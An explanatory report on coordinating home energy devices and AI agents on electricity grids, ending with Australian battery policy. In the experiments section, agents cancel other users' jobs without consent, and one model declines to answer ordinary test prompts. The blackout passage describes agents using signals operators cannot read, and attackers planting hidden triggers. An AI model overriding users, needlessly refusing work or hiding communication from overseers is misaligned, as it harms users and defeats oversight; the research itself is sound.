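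*Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games* (2016) finds that when each car optimizes only its own charging, the equilibrium gets closer to the best outcome for everybody as the number of cars grows. The difficulty is reaching that equilibrium, which is why the penalty or the averaging matters so much.

### Learning with and without messages

Agents can also find such patterns through reinforcement learning. *MARLEM* (2026) describes the main ways to train them. In joint training, the agents learn in a simulator that uses information about all of them, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations. In independent training, each agent's learning is also limited to its own observations and rewards. The benchmark is a central program that has all the information and chooses every agent's actions.

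*Automated Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources using Local Energy Markets*, a University of Alberta study by May (2024), tests agents that trade electricity within a neighbourhood. The market encourages prices that follow the ratio of local supply to local demand at each moment, so solar power is cheap when it is plentiful. An agent lowers its owner's bill by charging the home's battery at those times and discharging it when power is scarce, which also smooths the neighbourhood's demand.

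May calculated how fully rational agents would behave in this market, then trained learning agents that came close to that behaviour. The learning agents made the neighbourhood's demand less variable over several timescales, without sharing information or knowing the future. The market did better than the alternatives May tested, including homes that each managed their own equipment. However, the agents may not have trained entirely separately, because May calls the method "shared experience".

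In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads*, Mai, Nekoei and colleagues (2023) tested how much it helps for homes to exchange messages. Every four seconds, each agent chooses whether its air conditioner should be on or off, so that the group's total consumption follows a rapidly changing target. Each air conditioner draws 6 kW and must stay off for at least 40 seconds after it stops, to protect its compressor. Each agent's reward depends on the temperature in its own home and on how well the whole group follows the target.

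The table gives the typical error in following the target, in watts per home. With fixed messages, each agent tells a set number of neighbours its temperature error, whether its air conditioner is on and how much longer it must wait. With learned messages, the agents work out during training what to send.

| Homes | Ordinary thermostat | Trained, no messages | Trained, fixed messages | Trained, learned messages |
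|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 830 | 434 | 253 | 247 |
| 50 | 426 | 215 | 161 | 158 |
| 250 | 318 | 132 | 127 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 296 | 107 | 122 | 101 |

In a group of ten homes, learned messages cut the error by 43 per cent compared with no messages. Among 1,000 homes they cut it by only 6 per cent, and agents without messages did better than agents with fixed messages. In a large group, many individual errors cancel out, so a good average policy is nearly enough. But if all the errors were independent, going from 10 to 1,000 homes would have reduced the error of the agents without messages tenfold, to 43 watts. It fell only to 107 watts, so part of the error must be common to all the homes.

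The agents that exchanged no messages still trained jointly, and every four seconds they received both the target and the group's actual consumption. Someone would have to measure and broadcast that total, but the homes wouldn't need to contact one another.

Central control did not do better in these simulations. A simple central controller that always turned on the air conditioners in the warmest homes first soon ran out of units that were allowed to start, and its error exceeded 2,600 watts per home. Another central controller, which planned ahead, needed too much computing time to handle more than ten homes.

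### Joint and independent training compared

In a direct comparison on one task, Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, simulated 25 homes in a cold climate, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The homes had to keep their total demand constant all day while indoor temperatures stayed between 20 and 24°C. The agents trained on data for January and had to cope with February:

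| Type of control | Average deviation from the target | Typical hourly error | Time outside the temperature range | Discomfort (degree-hours per home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable and thermostat | 42% | 75% | 14% | 27 |
| Independent training | 25% | 61% | 18% | 47 |
| Joint training | 38% | 72% | 19% | 126 |
| Central control | 9% | 57% | 25% | 106 |
| Central control of batteries, local control of heating | 5% | 57% | 17% | 103 |

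Independently trained agents followed the target better than jointly trained ones and kept the homes more comfortable. But the two groups also used different learning algorithms, so independent training may not be the reason. Even the independent agents received a reward based on the whole district's performance, and an ordinary household's electricity bill would not provide such a reward.

The mixed arrangement followed the target most closely on average. It also spread the effort more evenly than full central control, which repeatedly made large changes in the same few homes. It kept homes within the temperature range for more of the time, but the deviations that did happen were large, which reduces its advantage in comfort. The central controller had perfect forecasts of weather and demand, so it would probably perform worse in practice.

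Salazar-Peña and colleagues compared both types of training with several algorithms. The balance between local supply and demand varied 31 per cent less with their best independently trained agents than with joint training, while full central control matched more trades between neighbours. The soft actor-critic algorithm did well under joint training but failed when agents trained independently. However, Mohammadi and colleagues used the same algorithm for their independent agents, which did comparatively well. The two studies therefore don't show that either type of training is better in general.

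Much of the coordination in the simulation by Salazar-Peña and colleagues comes from the reward. Leaving out penalties, it is

reward = own result × (1 + health of the whole system × agent's contribution to it)

When the system's health is 0.8, an agent whose own result is worth 10 points receives 14 if its contribution is 0.5 and 10 if it contributes nothing. The agents pursue their own reward, but the designer has built the grid's interest into it. In a real neighbourhood, somebody would have to measure each home's contribution and pay the bonus.

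### When some agents ignore the scheme

A home without an agent only reduces the amount of demand the British scheme can move. An agent that re-plans too often is a bigger problem. If 20 per cent of the homes in the two-hour example re-plan every day, and 5 per cent of the rest do so on any given day, the share in the earlier hour eventually swings between 39 and 61 per cent, instead of between 49 and 51.

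The hasty agents don't gain from this in the long run. They all move to the hour that was less busy yesterday, which makes it the busier one today, so they pay the higher price. But a single hasty agent gains for the first few days, while most homes are still in the crowded hour, so owners may want faster software whenever the weather or a new tariff changes which hours are expensive.

The car negotiation has a similar weakness, because the penalty is a term in each car's calculation and not necessarily a charge on the bill. Suppose δ is 20 in the two-hour example and one car in five leaves the penalty out. Those cars always put all their charging in the cheaper hour, and the fleet's plan keeps swinging between 43 and 57 per cent. A utility could make the penalty a real charge, but then owners whose cars have unusual needs would pay extra for them.

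Mihailescu, Ossowski and Klusch (2016), in *eCOOP*, designed a scheme that makes groups of homes responsible for their members. The operator asks for demand to move from one hour to another and offers a reward that depends on the amount moved. Homes form a coalition and commit to moving a certain amount, and the whole coalition pays a penalty if they move less. The shared penalty gives members a reason to choose reliable partners, but it can also punish homes that kept their promise.

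Mai and colleagues tested communication failures rather than deliberate rule-breaking. When half the messages were lost, the error for ten homes using fixed messages rose from 253 to 597 watts per home, while the error with learned messages barely changed. Differences between homes affected the learned messages more. In a group of 50 that had trained as identical homes, varying their insulation and other thermal properties raised the error from 158 to 184 watts with learned messages and from 161 to 285 watts with fixed ones.

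Independent learners may also have to adjust to other companies' software. Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026), in *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, point out that each agent treats the others as part of its environment, so mixing algorithms can change how well each one works. In their simulation, cars share a transformer that can serve only some of them at once, and if too many start charging, some are cut off at random. The price depends only on solar output, so a car learns that others have chosen the same time mainly by being cut off, which few owners would accept.

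### From simulated homes to real ones

Real-world trials have tested less than the simulations. Ramchurn and colleagues cite American trials in which homes responding to real-time prices reduced peak demand somewhat, but the devices only reacted to the price and did not learn to avoid running at the same time. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a field deployment of reinforcement learning in 13 buildings on a district heating network, which lowered peaks and saved energy without reducing comfort. None of these trials shows whether thousands of separately owned electrical devices would spread their demand.

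The air-conditioner agents learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 152 days. A household would not put up with months of bad decisions, so the agents would have to learn in a simulator first. Mai and colleagues trained each type of agent 16 times and reported results from the best, so a typical agent may do worse. The agents also need a realistic target. When the target was on average 30 per cent too high or too low for the homes' cooling needs, the error roughly doubled, even with learned messages.

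The weather can change faster than slow agents adapt. With α at 0.05, an agent makes a new heating plan once every 20 days on average, so a cold spell could end before most homes respond. Raising α would help agents keep up but bring back some of the swings. Exchanging plans every evening avoids this tradeoff but requires more communication.

The settings that limit how quickly agents change their plans are software, and one company may control them in a very large number of homes. If an update makes every agent re-plan on the same night, the homes behave that night as if α were 1. A company could prevent this by installing updates in small batches, just as the agents re-plan a few at a time.

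## A blackout scenario built on interacting AI agents

In the simulation of air conditioners, agents that learned what messages to send one another followed a shared target more closely than agents that sent none. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, describes how the same ability could contribute to a blackout. In its scenario, AI agents manage loads and forecast demand without global coordination. The agents invent signals that people can't read, an attacker or a fault disrupts those signals, and the failure spreads to the physical grid.

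The scenario is exploratory. The three researchers set out to identify and categorize risks, and they don't estimate how likely a blackout is. The beginning and end of their chain of events resemble what has happened on real grids, but the middle is based mostly on laboratory work and assumptions.

### Agents at four levels

Darius and colleagues imagine AI agents throughout the electricity system:

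| Level | Agents | Their work |
|---|---|---|
| Home | A home energy manager and agents for heating, appliances, solar panels and a battery | Lower the bill, keep the home comfortable, use its own solar power |
| Virtual power plant | An aggregator agent | Combine many homes and sell their flexibility |
| National grid | Agents for forecasting, congestion, reserves and cyber security | Predict supply and demand, relieve overloaded lines, adjust reserves, detect attacks |
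| Cross-border grid | Agents for trading, frequency and congestion | Match bids between countries and stop disturbances from spreading |

A control centre monitors the national and cross-border levels through sensors and remotely operated switches. The researchers acknowledge that human operators run the national grid today and that they assume it has AI agents. They also assume that household devices are agents.

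Some homes in the scenario have a contract with a virtual power plant, while others trade on an open market through their own energy manager. Neighbours who share a transformer may therefore have agents that follow different companies' instructions.

### Traders that follow a rising price

The first of the scenario's four patterns is herding among trading programs. Several programs read the same encouraging forecast and buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Others buy because the price is rising, and trade news about the increase attracts still more buyers. The price no longer reflects the cost of generation, and eventually an unexpected event or a wave of selling brings it down.

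Traders who buy because a price has risen push it up further, so this feedback can keep the price rising even without a delay. The herding batteries in the Belgian simulation instead push a high price back down, and they overshoot only because of the delay.

The evidence comes mainly from finance. Darius and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010 and Chang and colleagues' finding that market participants followed one another more closely during extreme oil price swings and crises. Neither example shows trading programs inflating the price of electricity. The suggested trigger, a forecast of plentiful wind or sun, is also odd because it would normally lower the price.

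Delivery deadlines limit bubbles in electricity trading. A trader who has bought power for six o'clock must use or sell it by then, or settle the difference at the imbalance price. A bubble could still cause a physical shortage if it gave companies a reason to stay short of power, as high exchange prices did in Germany in June 2019. Germany's later changes to the imbalance price weaken that incentive.

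### High prices without an agreement

In the second pattern, tacit collusion, competing companies keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Each company's software learns that its rivals will match a price increase and respond to a price cut.

Suppose a system operator needs 100 MW every hour and two aggregators can each supply all of it at a cost of €50 per MWh. The operator buys from the cheaper one, or half from each if their bids are equal. If both bid €100, each makes a profit of €2,500 an hour. An aggregator that cuts its bid to €95 sells the full amount and makes €4,500. But if the rival responds with a price war that leaves both with almost no profit, the first aggregator loses more in the next hour than the €2,000 it gained. Software that learns from many such hours may settle on the high price.

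The risk of collusion is greater if both companies use the same vendor's software, because the vendor can pass on common pricing rules or use confidential data from both. Darius and colleagues point to allegations in the United States that landlords used RealPage's software in this way to raise rents. Paudel and Das simulated learning programs that set prices for car charging. Their index of tacit collusion ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which the Fraunhofer researchers interpret as moderate collusion. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, has also warned of the risk.

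Collusion would harm customers, but its connection to a blackout is weak because the scenario describes only higher bids. It would threaten supply more directly if companies withheld capacity to raise the price.

### Markets with mixed strategies

In the third pattern, some agents follow trends, some bet against prices that seem too high or too low, and some manipulate the others. A manipulator might make a few small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, wait for the followers to buy, and then sell to them. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce a chaotic series of bubbles and crashes.

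A simple model shows why agents that bet against the trend may not be enough to calm a market:

next price change = f × last price change − c × distance from the normal price

Here f is the strength of the followers and c is the strength of the agents betting against them. With c at 0.5, each full swing of the price is about a third smaller than the one before if f is 0.9, and about 50% larger if f is 1.1. Once f is above 1, raising c can change the timing of the swings but can't make them die out. In practice, traders' budgets would eventually limit the growth.

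Neither the model nor the scenario measures how strong the followers are in any electricity market. The scenario's evidence for manipulation comes from research on simulated financial trading. The calculation for Belgium and the Netherlands, in which a battery owner briefly worsens an imbalance to raise the price, is more relevant to the grid but also theoretical.

### Signals that agents invent

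The fourth pattern is emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signals during training. Suppose two home batteries share a transformer that can supply only one at a time. The first can send the second a 0 or a 1, and both receive a reward when they avoid an overload. At first the signals mean nothing. If the first battery happens to send 1 before charging and the second happens to wait, the reward strengthens both habits. The opposite code would work equally well, so which one they adopt depends on chance.

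Researchers call this kind of exercise a Lewis signalling game. Real learning agents may exchange long lists of numbers instead of a single digit, and the meaning can depend on what each agent has recently observed. An engineer can record every message without knowing what it means. Some programs translate such codes into ordinary language, but according to Darius and colleagues, the translations sometimes contain made-up details.

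The attraction is efficiency. The researchers cite a method by Zhang and colleagues in which agents send a message only when a causal model indicates one is needed. In smart-grid tests, the method reduced communication by up to 30 to 40 per cent and kept voltage at least as stable.

Learned signals may work poorly when the task, the surroundings or the group of agents changes, but they are not always more fragile than human-designed signals. In the air-conditioner simulation, agents with learned signals coped much better with lost messages than agents with fixed ones. Engineers can also test a code they can't read by blocking or altering messages in a simulator and observing what the devices do.

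### Seven steps to a blackout

Darius and colleagues connect these ideas in a chain:

1. Agents manage loads, forecast renewable output and respond to requests, each adapting its behaviour without global coordination.
2. To solve shared problems such as unstable voltage, they develop their own signals.
3. Operators can't read the signals, so they have trouble finding faults or deciding what normal communication looks like.
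4. The agents come to depend on a form of cooperation that works well in familiar conditions but fails in unfamiliar ones.
5. An attacker learns the code and sends false signals, or a software fault disrupts it.
6. Cooperation breaks down, and protective functions that depend on it stop working.
7. Failures spread through the power and communication networks and cause a blackout, which lasts longer because operators can't easily find the cause.

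Some later steps also reinforce earlier ones. For example, a breakdown makes the remaining agents easier to manipulate. The researchers suggest that mandatory security audits or other regulation might interrupt the process, but they leave prevention to future work.

The table separates the evidence for each step from what the scenario assumes:

| Step | Evidence from grids | Evidence from elsewhere | What remains assumed |
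|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate agents | Uncoordinated devices have disturbed real grids | None needed | Learning agents at every level |
| 2. Invented signals | Research on grid control, including simulated homes | Laboratory games | That companies would use such signals on a real grid |
| 3. Unreadable signals | Research on detecting intruders | Studies of learned codes | That operators would depend on them |
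| 4. Fragile cooperation | Research on how failures spread through networks | Laboratory tests of learned codes | That grid stability would depend on a fragile code |
| 5. Manipulation | Research on false measurements | Attacks on learning agents | That an attacker could learn the grid agents' code |
| 6. Breakdown | None for AI agents | Laboratory games and simulated attacks | That protection would fail with the agents |
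| 7. Blackout | Real blackouts | None needed | That AI agents would be the cause |

Evidence from finance supports the trading patterns but none of the seven steps. The evidence for the sixth step has the least to do with grids. In a game run by Piatti and colleagues, language models, which are AI programs that work with text, shared a limited resource. Of 15 models, only the most advanced sometimes avoided using it up, and the best survival rate was below 54 per cent. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Another source, by Chen and colleagues, shows that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that makes cooperating agents choose the worst available action. Neither experiment tested whether a grid's protective equipment would fail.

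For the last step, Darius and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power and communication failures worsened each other, and a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut power to about 225,000 households. These events show that failures can spread and that attackers can cause blackouts, but AI agents caused neither.

The likelihood of a long chain also depends heavily on the chance of each step. If every step after the first had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the full chain would occur in 1.6 per cent of cases. At 90 per cent, it would occur in 53 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances, so the scenario can't support a forecast.

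A disturbance can occur without all seven steps. The data centres in Virginia disconnected 1,500 MW of load, and this involved no learning, secret signals or attacker. Shared settings are a more immediate concern than invented languages because they have already caused large losses of load and require no new technology.

### One AI agent for everyone, or one for each user

Two experiments from 2026 tested how well language models coordinate when they share limited resources, though neither took place on a grid. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, though not every model in every task. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Qwen3.8-max.

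The scenarios covered four tasks: researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers competed to finish software changes before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranged a shared meal or trip. The table gives results for the two Claude models when team members could exchange messages. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

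| Task | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, coordinators fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Without messages, teams reached only 7 and 2 per cent of the best result on the computing budget. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages.

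The teams failed in different ways. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result can hide poor treatment of individual users.

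In at least 94 per cent of the group bookings, the user's request was on its way to the agent that completed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 per cent. As with the delayed balancing price, the information didn't help when it arrived after the decision.

At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues also improved results without central control, by giving every agent stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives. The success rate rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 teams and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5 teams, higher than for teams that had a coordinator but not those instructions. In the computing-budget scenario, adding a team leader helped at every team size.

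In the group bookings, letting only a leader complete the order barely helped, but a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. With this check, 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when repeated, compared with 46 per cent when repeated without any change. The best remedy therefore depended on whether agents lacked priorities, instructions or timely information.

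These results don't transfer directly to electricity. In the computing task, an agent that does nothing leaves its user's jobs unfinished, while an idle battery agent may do no harm. The largest team had 52 agents, far fewer than the number of homes in a virtual power plant.

### Nine agents and two servers

The other experiment more closely resembles batteries reacting to the same price. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked language-model agents to choose between two simulated servers. Each agent had to complete one job before a deadline and couldn't see what the others chose.

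In a preliminary test, groups of 16 GPT-6 Luna agents chose between server A, which could process six jobs per round, and server B, which could process two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose A. The ten whose requests were rejected then all chose B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

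The main test begins after A has recovered from a failure. Nine jobs remain and there is one round left. An outdated status report still lists A as unavailable, but the agents also see a record of a successful request there. If m agents choose A and b choose B:

completed jobs = the smaller of m and 6 + the smaller of b and 2

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. If all nine chose A, they would complete only six and leave B idle. If each agent chose independently, picking A with the best possible probability of about 74 per cent, they would complete an average of 7.4 jobs.

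All five models fell short of that average. Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and completed 4.88 jobs.

The researchers then gave the agents random numbers without saying what they were for. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. The set of numbers was the same in both versions, and each model ran with 24 groups per version. The table shows the average number of completed jobs:

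| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Every Haiku agent chose A in every version. Luna's small improvement may be due to chance. Opus was not in this comparison because it had often refused to answer when an earlier test included a number.

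Sol's agents tended to choose B when their number was high. When the members of a group had different numbers, only some of them did so, but with a common number the whole group could lean towards B, which explains why Sol did worse with a common number than with none. Across all groups, Sol sent almost as many requests to A with different numbers (158 of 216) as with common ones (160), but the groups completed two more jobs when their members made different choices.

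Different numbers serve much the same purpose as the random delays in British car chargers, but these language models were not told to use them. When Ezaki and colleagues explicitly told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Telling agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem, as Haiku still always chose A.

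Crowding did no harm when the chosen server had enough capacity or when agents had another round to finish their jobs. It is riskier on a grid, because a transformer heats up if every battery connected to it charges at once, whereas a server can reject excess requests without damage. The experiment tested only two servers, and the same model sometimes responded differently to identical prompts on different dates, so the results show that informed agents can crowd together but not how often home energy agents would.

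### Advice and action in 2026

The AI agents in these experiments acted on their own, whereas grid control rooms mostly use AI for advice. In *Market Insight*, the consultancy Verdantix describes growing use of AI for forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but limited use for autonomous real-time control because of security, regulatory and operational risks.

Official projects fit that description. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool from an American national laboratory that uses an AI model to help operators interpret alarms. It is part of eGridGPT, a project that recommends actions but leaves authority with operators, according to an industry post on Energy Central. The US Department of Energy is funding further tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). The Texas grid operator,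 ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026).

OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a vendor's account of lessons from California's system operator and others, also recommends keeping a person in control. Its example is a program that answers an operator's question about which outages affect the power link between California and Oregon. Such a program can't switch off a line by itself, though it could still mislead an operator.

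Grids already use automation that acts without human approval, such as Belgium's automatic reserves and the circuit breakers in Virginia. These systems follow rules that engineers set, unlike the scenario's agents, which keep changing their behaviour and invent their own signals.

Home energy software already has more freedom to act. In the Alberta experiment, software scheduled car charging, and drivers rarely overrode it. Home batteries also respond to prices without needing their owners' approval each time. This supports the scenario's assumption that home devices can act alone, but Darius and colleagues do not document any devices that learn a private code with their neighbours.

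Even AI that only advises operators can be hard to inspect. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI found a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If operators routinely accept a program's recommendations, it matters less whether the program advises or acts.

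### Current guidance and law

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including Germany, Britain and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with CISA, the American cyber security agency, as the lead. The guidance covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. CISA warns that models can become less accurate as conditions change and that AI can bypass safety processes, and it calls for human oversight and continuous monitoring. The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on certain high-risk uses of AI, including some in critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's guidelines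 on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. In North America, the mandatory cyber security standards for the grid mostly predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it, according to an opinion post on Energy Central.

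## Australia's choices about seeing and controlling home batteries

Grid control rooms still use AI mostly for advice, but in Australia software already runs hundreds of thousands of home batteries. The market operator doesn't know in advance what most of them will do. A rule from December 2024 would let fleets of home batteries bid into the wholesale market and follow instructions as power stations do. In August 2026 the operator asked to postpone the rule's full start by up to two and a half years, while households are still installing batteries quickly.

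### How many batteries there are and who controls them

A federal subsidy for home batteries began on 1 July 2025. After a revision in May 2026, it covered around 30 per cent of the installation cost, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Consumer energy resources* (2026). Households installed an average of 40,000 subsidised batteries a month in the first nine months, then rushed to install 78,000 in April, before the subsidy for large batteries fell. The average battery size then dropped from 36 kWh to 23 kWh.

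The regulator reported in *Record battery and solar growth reshaping energy grid* (2026) that Australia had over 400,000 subsidised batteries by mid-May 2026, including some awaiting approval, with a total capacity of 11.4 GWh. Vorrath (2026) reported in *"Deniers and delayers:" Bowen marks 600,000 cheaper home batteries* that the energy minister marked the 600,000th battery in November. If the batteries added since May average 23 kWh, total capacity is now up to about 16 GWh.

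Australia also has older home batteries. In *Record home battery surge charges up Australia's biggest power station* (2026), the Clean Energy Council, the industry's association, counts 454,753 home batteries at the end of 2025, including about 183,000 sold in the previous six months. Subtracting those leaves roughly 270,000 from before the subsidy.

*Australia's battery boom transforming the energy grid* (Mehra, 2026) reports that only about 24 per cent of battery owners belong to a virtual power plant, a fleet of batteries that one company operates as a unit. The figure comes from a newspaper, not an official source. If it holds for the 600,000 subsidised batteries and each can supply 5 kW, virtual power plants control about 720 MW and individual households about 2,280 MW.

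Home batteries have already shifted some demand in the eastern grid from the evening peak to the daytime. As a result, daytime demand from April to June 2026 was higher than a year earlier, according to the *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026) from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). The shift helps the grid and needed no central control. A battery that stores its own home's solar power by day and runs the house in the evening is also fairly easy to forecast from the weather and the household's habits.

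### Why unseen batteries spoil the forecast

Batteries that follow the wholesale price are harder to forecast. Every five minutes, AEMO forecasts demand in the National Electricity Market (NEM), the wholesale market of the eastern and southern states. It accepts the cheapest offers that will meet that demand and sets the price from the most expensive offer it needs. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, explains in *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024) that the forecast assumes demand won't react to that price.

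Suppose AEMO forecasts demand of 10,000 MW. Generators offer 9,700 MW at less than A$300 per MWh and the next 300 MW at A$600, so the price is A$600. Unknown to AEMO, 200,000 home batteries discharge at 3 kW each whenever the price reaches A$300. They supply 600 MW, so the generators produce 600 MW too much. AEMO has to pay for reserves to reduce output, and everyone buying at the wholesale price pays A$600.

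If the batteries had offered their 600 MW at $300, AEMO would have used only 300 MW of it. The generators would have supplied the other 9,700 MW, and the price would have been $300.

AEMO can also underestimate demand. If it assumes that demand from the grid will stay at 9,400 MW for the next five minutes, the price falls below $300, the batteries stop discharging, and the grid is 600 MW short. Batteries that start charging when the price is low cause a shortage in the same way. A price based on old demand can therefore produce the same swings here as in the model by Roozbehani and colleagues, though AEMO's actual forecasts use more information than the last period's demand.

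Joining a virtual power plant doesn't solve this problem by itself. The company running the fleet knows what its batteries will do, but AEMO doesn't unless the company submits bids. A fleet whose batteries all respond to the price together can cause a larger sudden forecast error than the same batteries acting separately.

Consultants working for the AEMC estimated that such errors would cost $1.47 billion to $1.83 billion in 2023 dollars up to 2050 if Australia did nothing. Reserves for controlling frequency made up more than half of that, and the rest came from needlessly expensive generation, emergency supplies and extra emissions. Consumers would also pay generators $12 billion to $13 billion more through higher prices. The AEMC left that sum out of its estimate of benefits because it moves money from one group to another.

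Australia's options range from watching the batteries to switching equipment off:

| Degree of oversight | What the operator or network can do | What stays with the owner or fleet company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Measure how batteries affect forecasts | Everything | AEMO publishes figures every quarter |
| Changing export limits | Set a ceiling at each connection | Anything below the ceiling | Networks must consult fleet companies on the design |
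| Voluntary scheduling | Accept bids and set targets for a fleet | Whether to join, what to bid and which homes respond | Trials planned from 2027, full start perhaps in late 2029 |
| Emergency switching | Turn equipment off | Nothing while the order lasts | In use for solar, with rules for low demand under review |

### Measuring the effect

The 2024 rule requires AEMO to report on how price-responsive devices affect its forecasts and what it is doing to improve the forecasts. It also requires the Australian Energy Regulator to estimate the cost of the forecast errors every year. AEMO published its first quarterly dashboard in April 2026, according to its *Integrating Price Responsive Resources into the NEM Frequently Asked Questions*. The dashboard shows trends in forecast accuracy and the uptake of devices such as batteries, and an annual report adds commentary, as described in AEMO's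 *Unscheduled price responsive resources monitoring and reporting*.

AEMO can see from these records that its forecasts are getting worse on evenings with high prices, and it can adjust its methods, but it can't tell what a particular fleet will do in the next five minutes. A quarterly count also goes out of date quickly. Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (2026) reports that household battery capacity in the eastern grid grew by 41 per cent between the end of March and the end of June 2026, to 11,321 MWh. If the batteries' response grows with capacity, a forecasting model fitted to that response in March would have underestimated it by nearly a third in June.

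AEMO had originally proposed going further, with a "visibility mode" in which companies would submit bids for information only. The AEMC rejected this because the bids would cost money to prepare and would not affect which generators ran.

The AEMC considered more seriously a proposal for retailers to forecast how their customers respond to prices, and for AEMO to include those forecasts when it matched supply to demand. Retailers usually have the best information about their customers, and payments could reward accurate forecasts. The AEMC decided against the proposal in 2024, partly because the devices were not yet seriously disrupting AEMO's forecasts.

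That judgement predates the battery subsidy. A government review of the wholesale market has since produced a draft "Market Visibility Framework", and AEMO wants to be able to adapt its new computer systems to it. The monitoring reports should help show whether the AEMC's reason for waiting still holds.

### Export limits that change

Local network companies protect their wires partly by limiting how much power each home may export. A fixed limit has to be safe on the worst day of the year, so it is too strict on most other days. A flexible export limit changes with network conditions.

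Suppose a feeder, the line serving a neighbourhood, can accept 300 kW, and 100 homes could each export 5 kW. If they all did, the total would be 500 kW, so the network company limits each home to 3 kW. On an evening when only 40 homes have power to export, the limit holds them to 120 kW, although the feeder could have accepted their full 200 kW.

A limit that took account of the number of exporting homes would be

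limit per exporting home = the smaller of 5 kW and (300 kW ÷ number of exporting homes)

| Homes exporting | Flow with a 3 kW limit | Flow with an informed limit | Unused by the 3 kW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 kW | 200 kW | 80 kW |
| 60 | 180 kW | 300 kW | 120 kW |
| 75 | 225 kW | 300 kW | 75 kW |
| 100 | 300 kW | 300 kW | 0 |

The loss is largest when 60 homes export, because that is the most the feeder can take at full power. Information about consumption would allow a few more homes to export. If the homes that aren't exporting each draw 1 kW, they use some of their neighbours' power before it leaves the feeder, and 66 homes can export 5 kW each.

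But the network company needs to know what the homes are about to do. If it raises everyone's limit to 5 kW because only 40 homes are exporting, and a price spike then leads the other 60 to export too, the flow jumps to 500 kW. It is safer to ask homes for their plans in advance. The 40 homes that intend to export get 5 kW each, and the remaining 100 kW of capacity gives the other 60 a limit of about 1.7 kW each. Even if every home then exports up to its limit, the total is 300 kW.

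Changing limits can also conflict with commitments in the wholesale market. If a company has promised AEMO 300 kW from these 100 homes and the network company cuts the limit to 2 kW per home just before delivery, the homes can deliver only 200 kW. Companies told the AEMC that this would make it harder for them to take part in scheduling.

The AEMC agreed the problem was material but thought flexible limits were too early in their development to regulate in this rule. Instead, it required network companies to consult companies with scheduled fleets when designing the limits, particularly about how early each limit becomes final. This requirement doesn't guarantee the fleet companies any notice.

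### Bidding home batteries into the market

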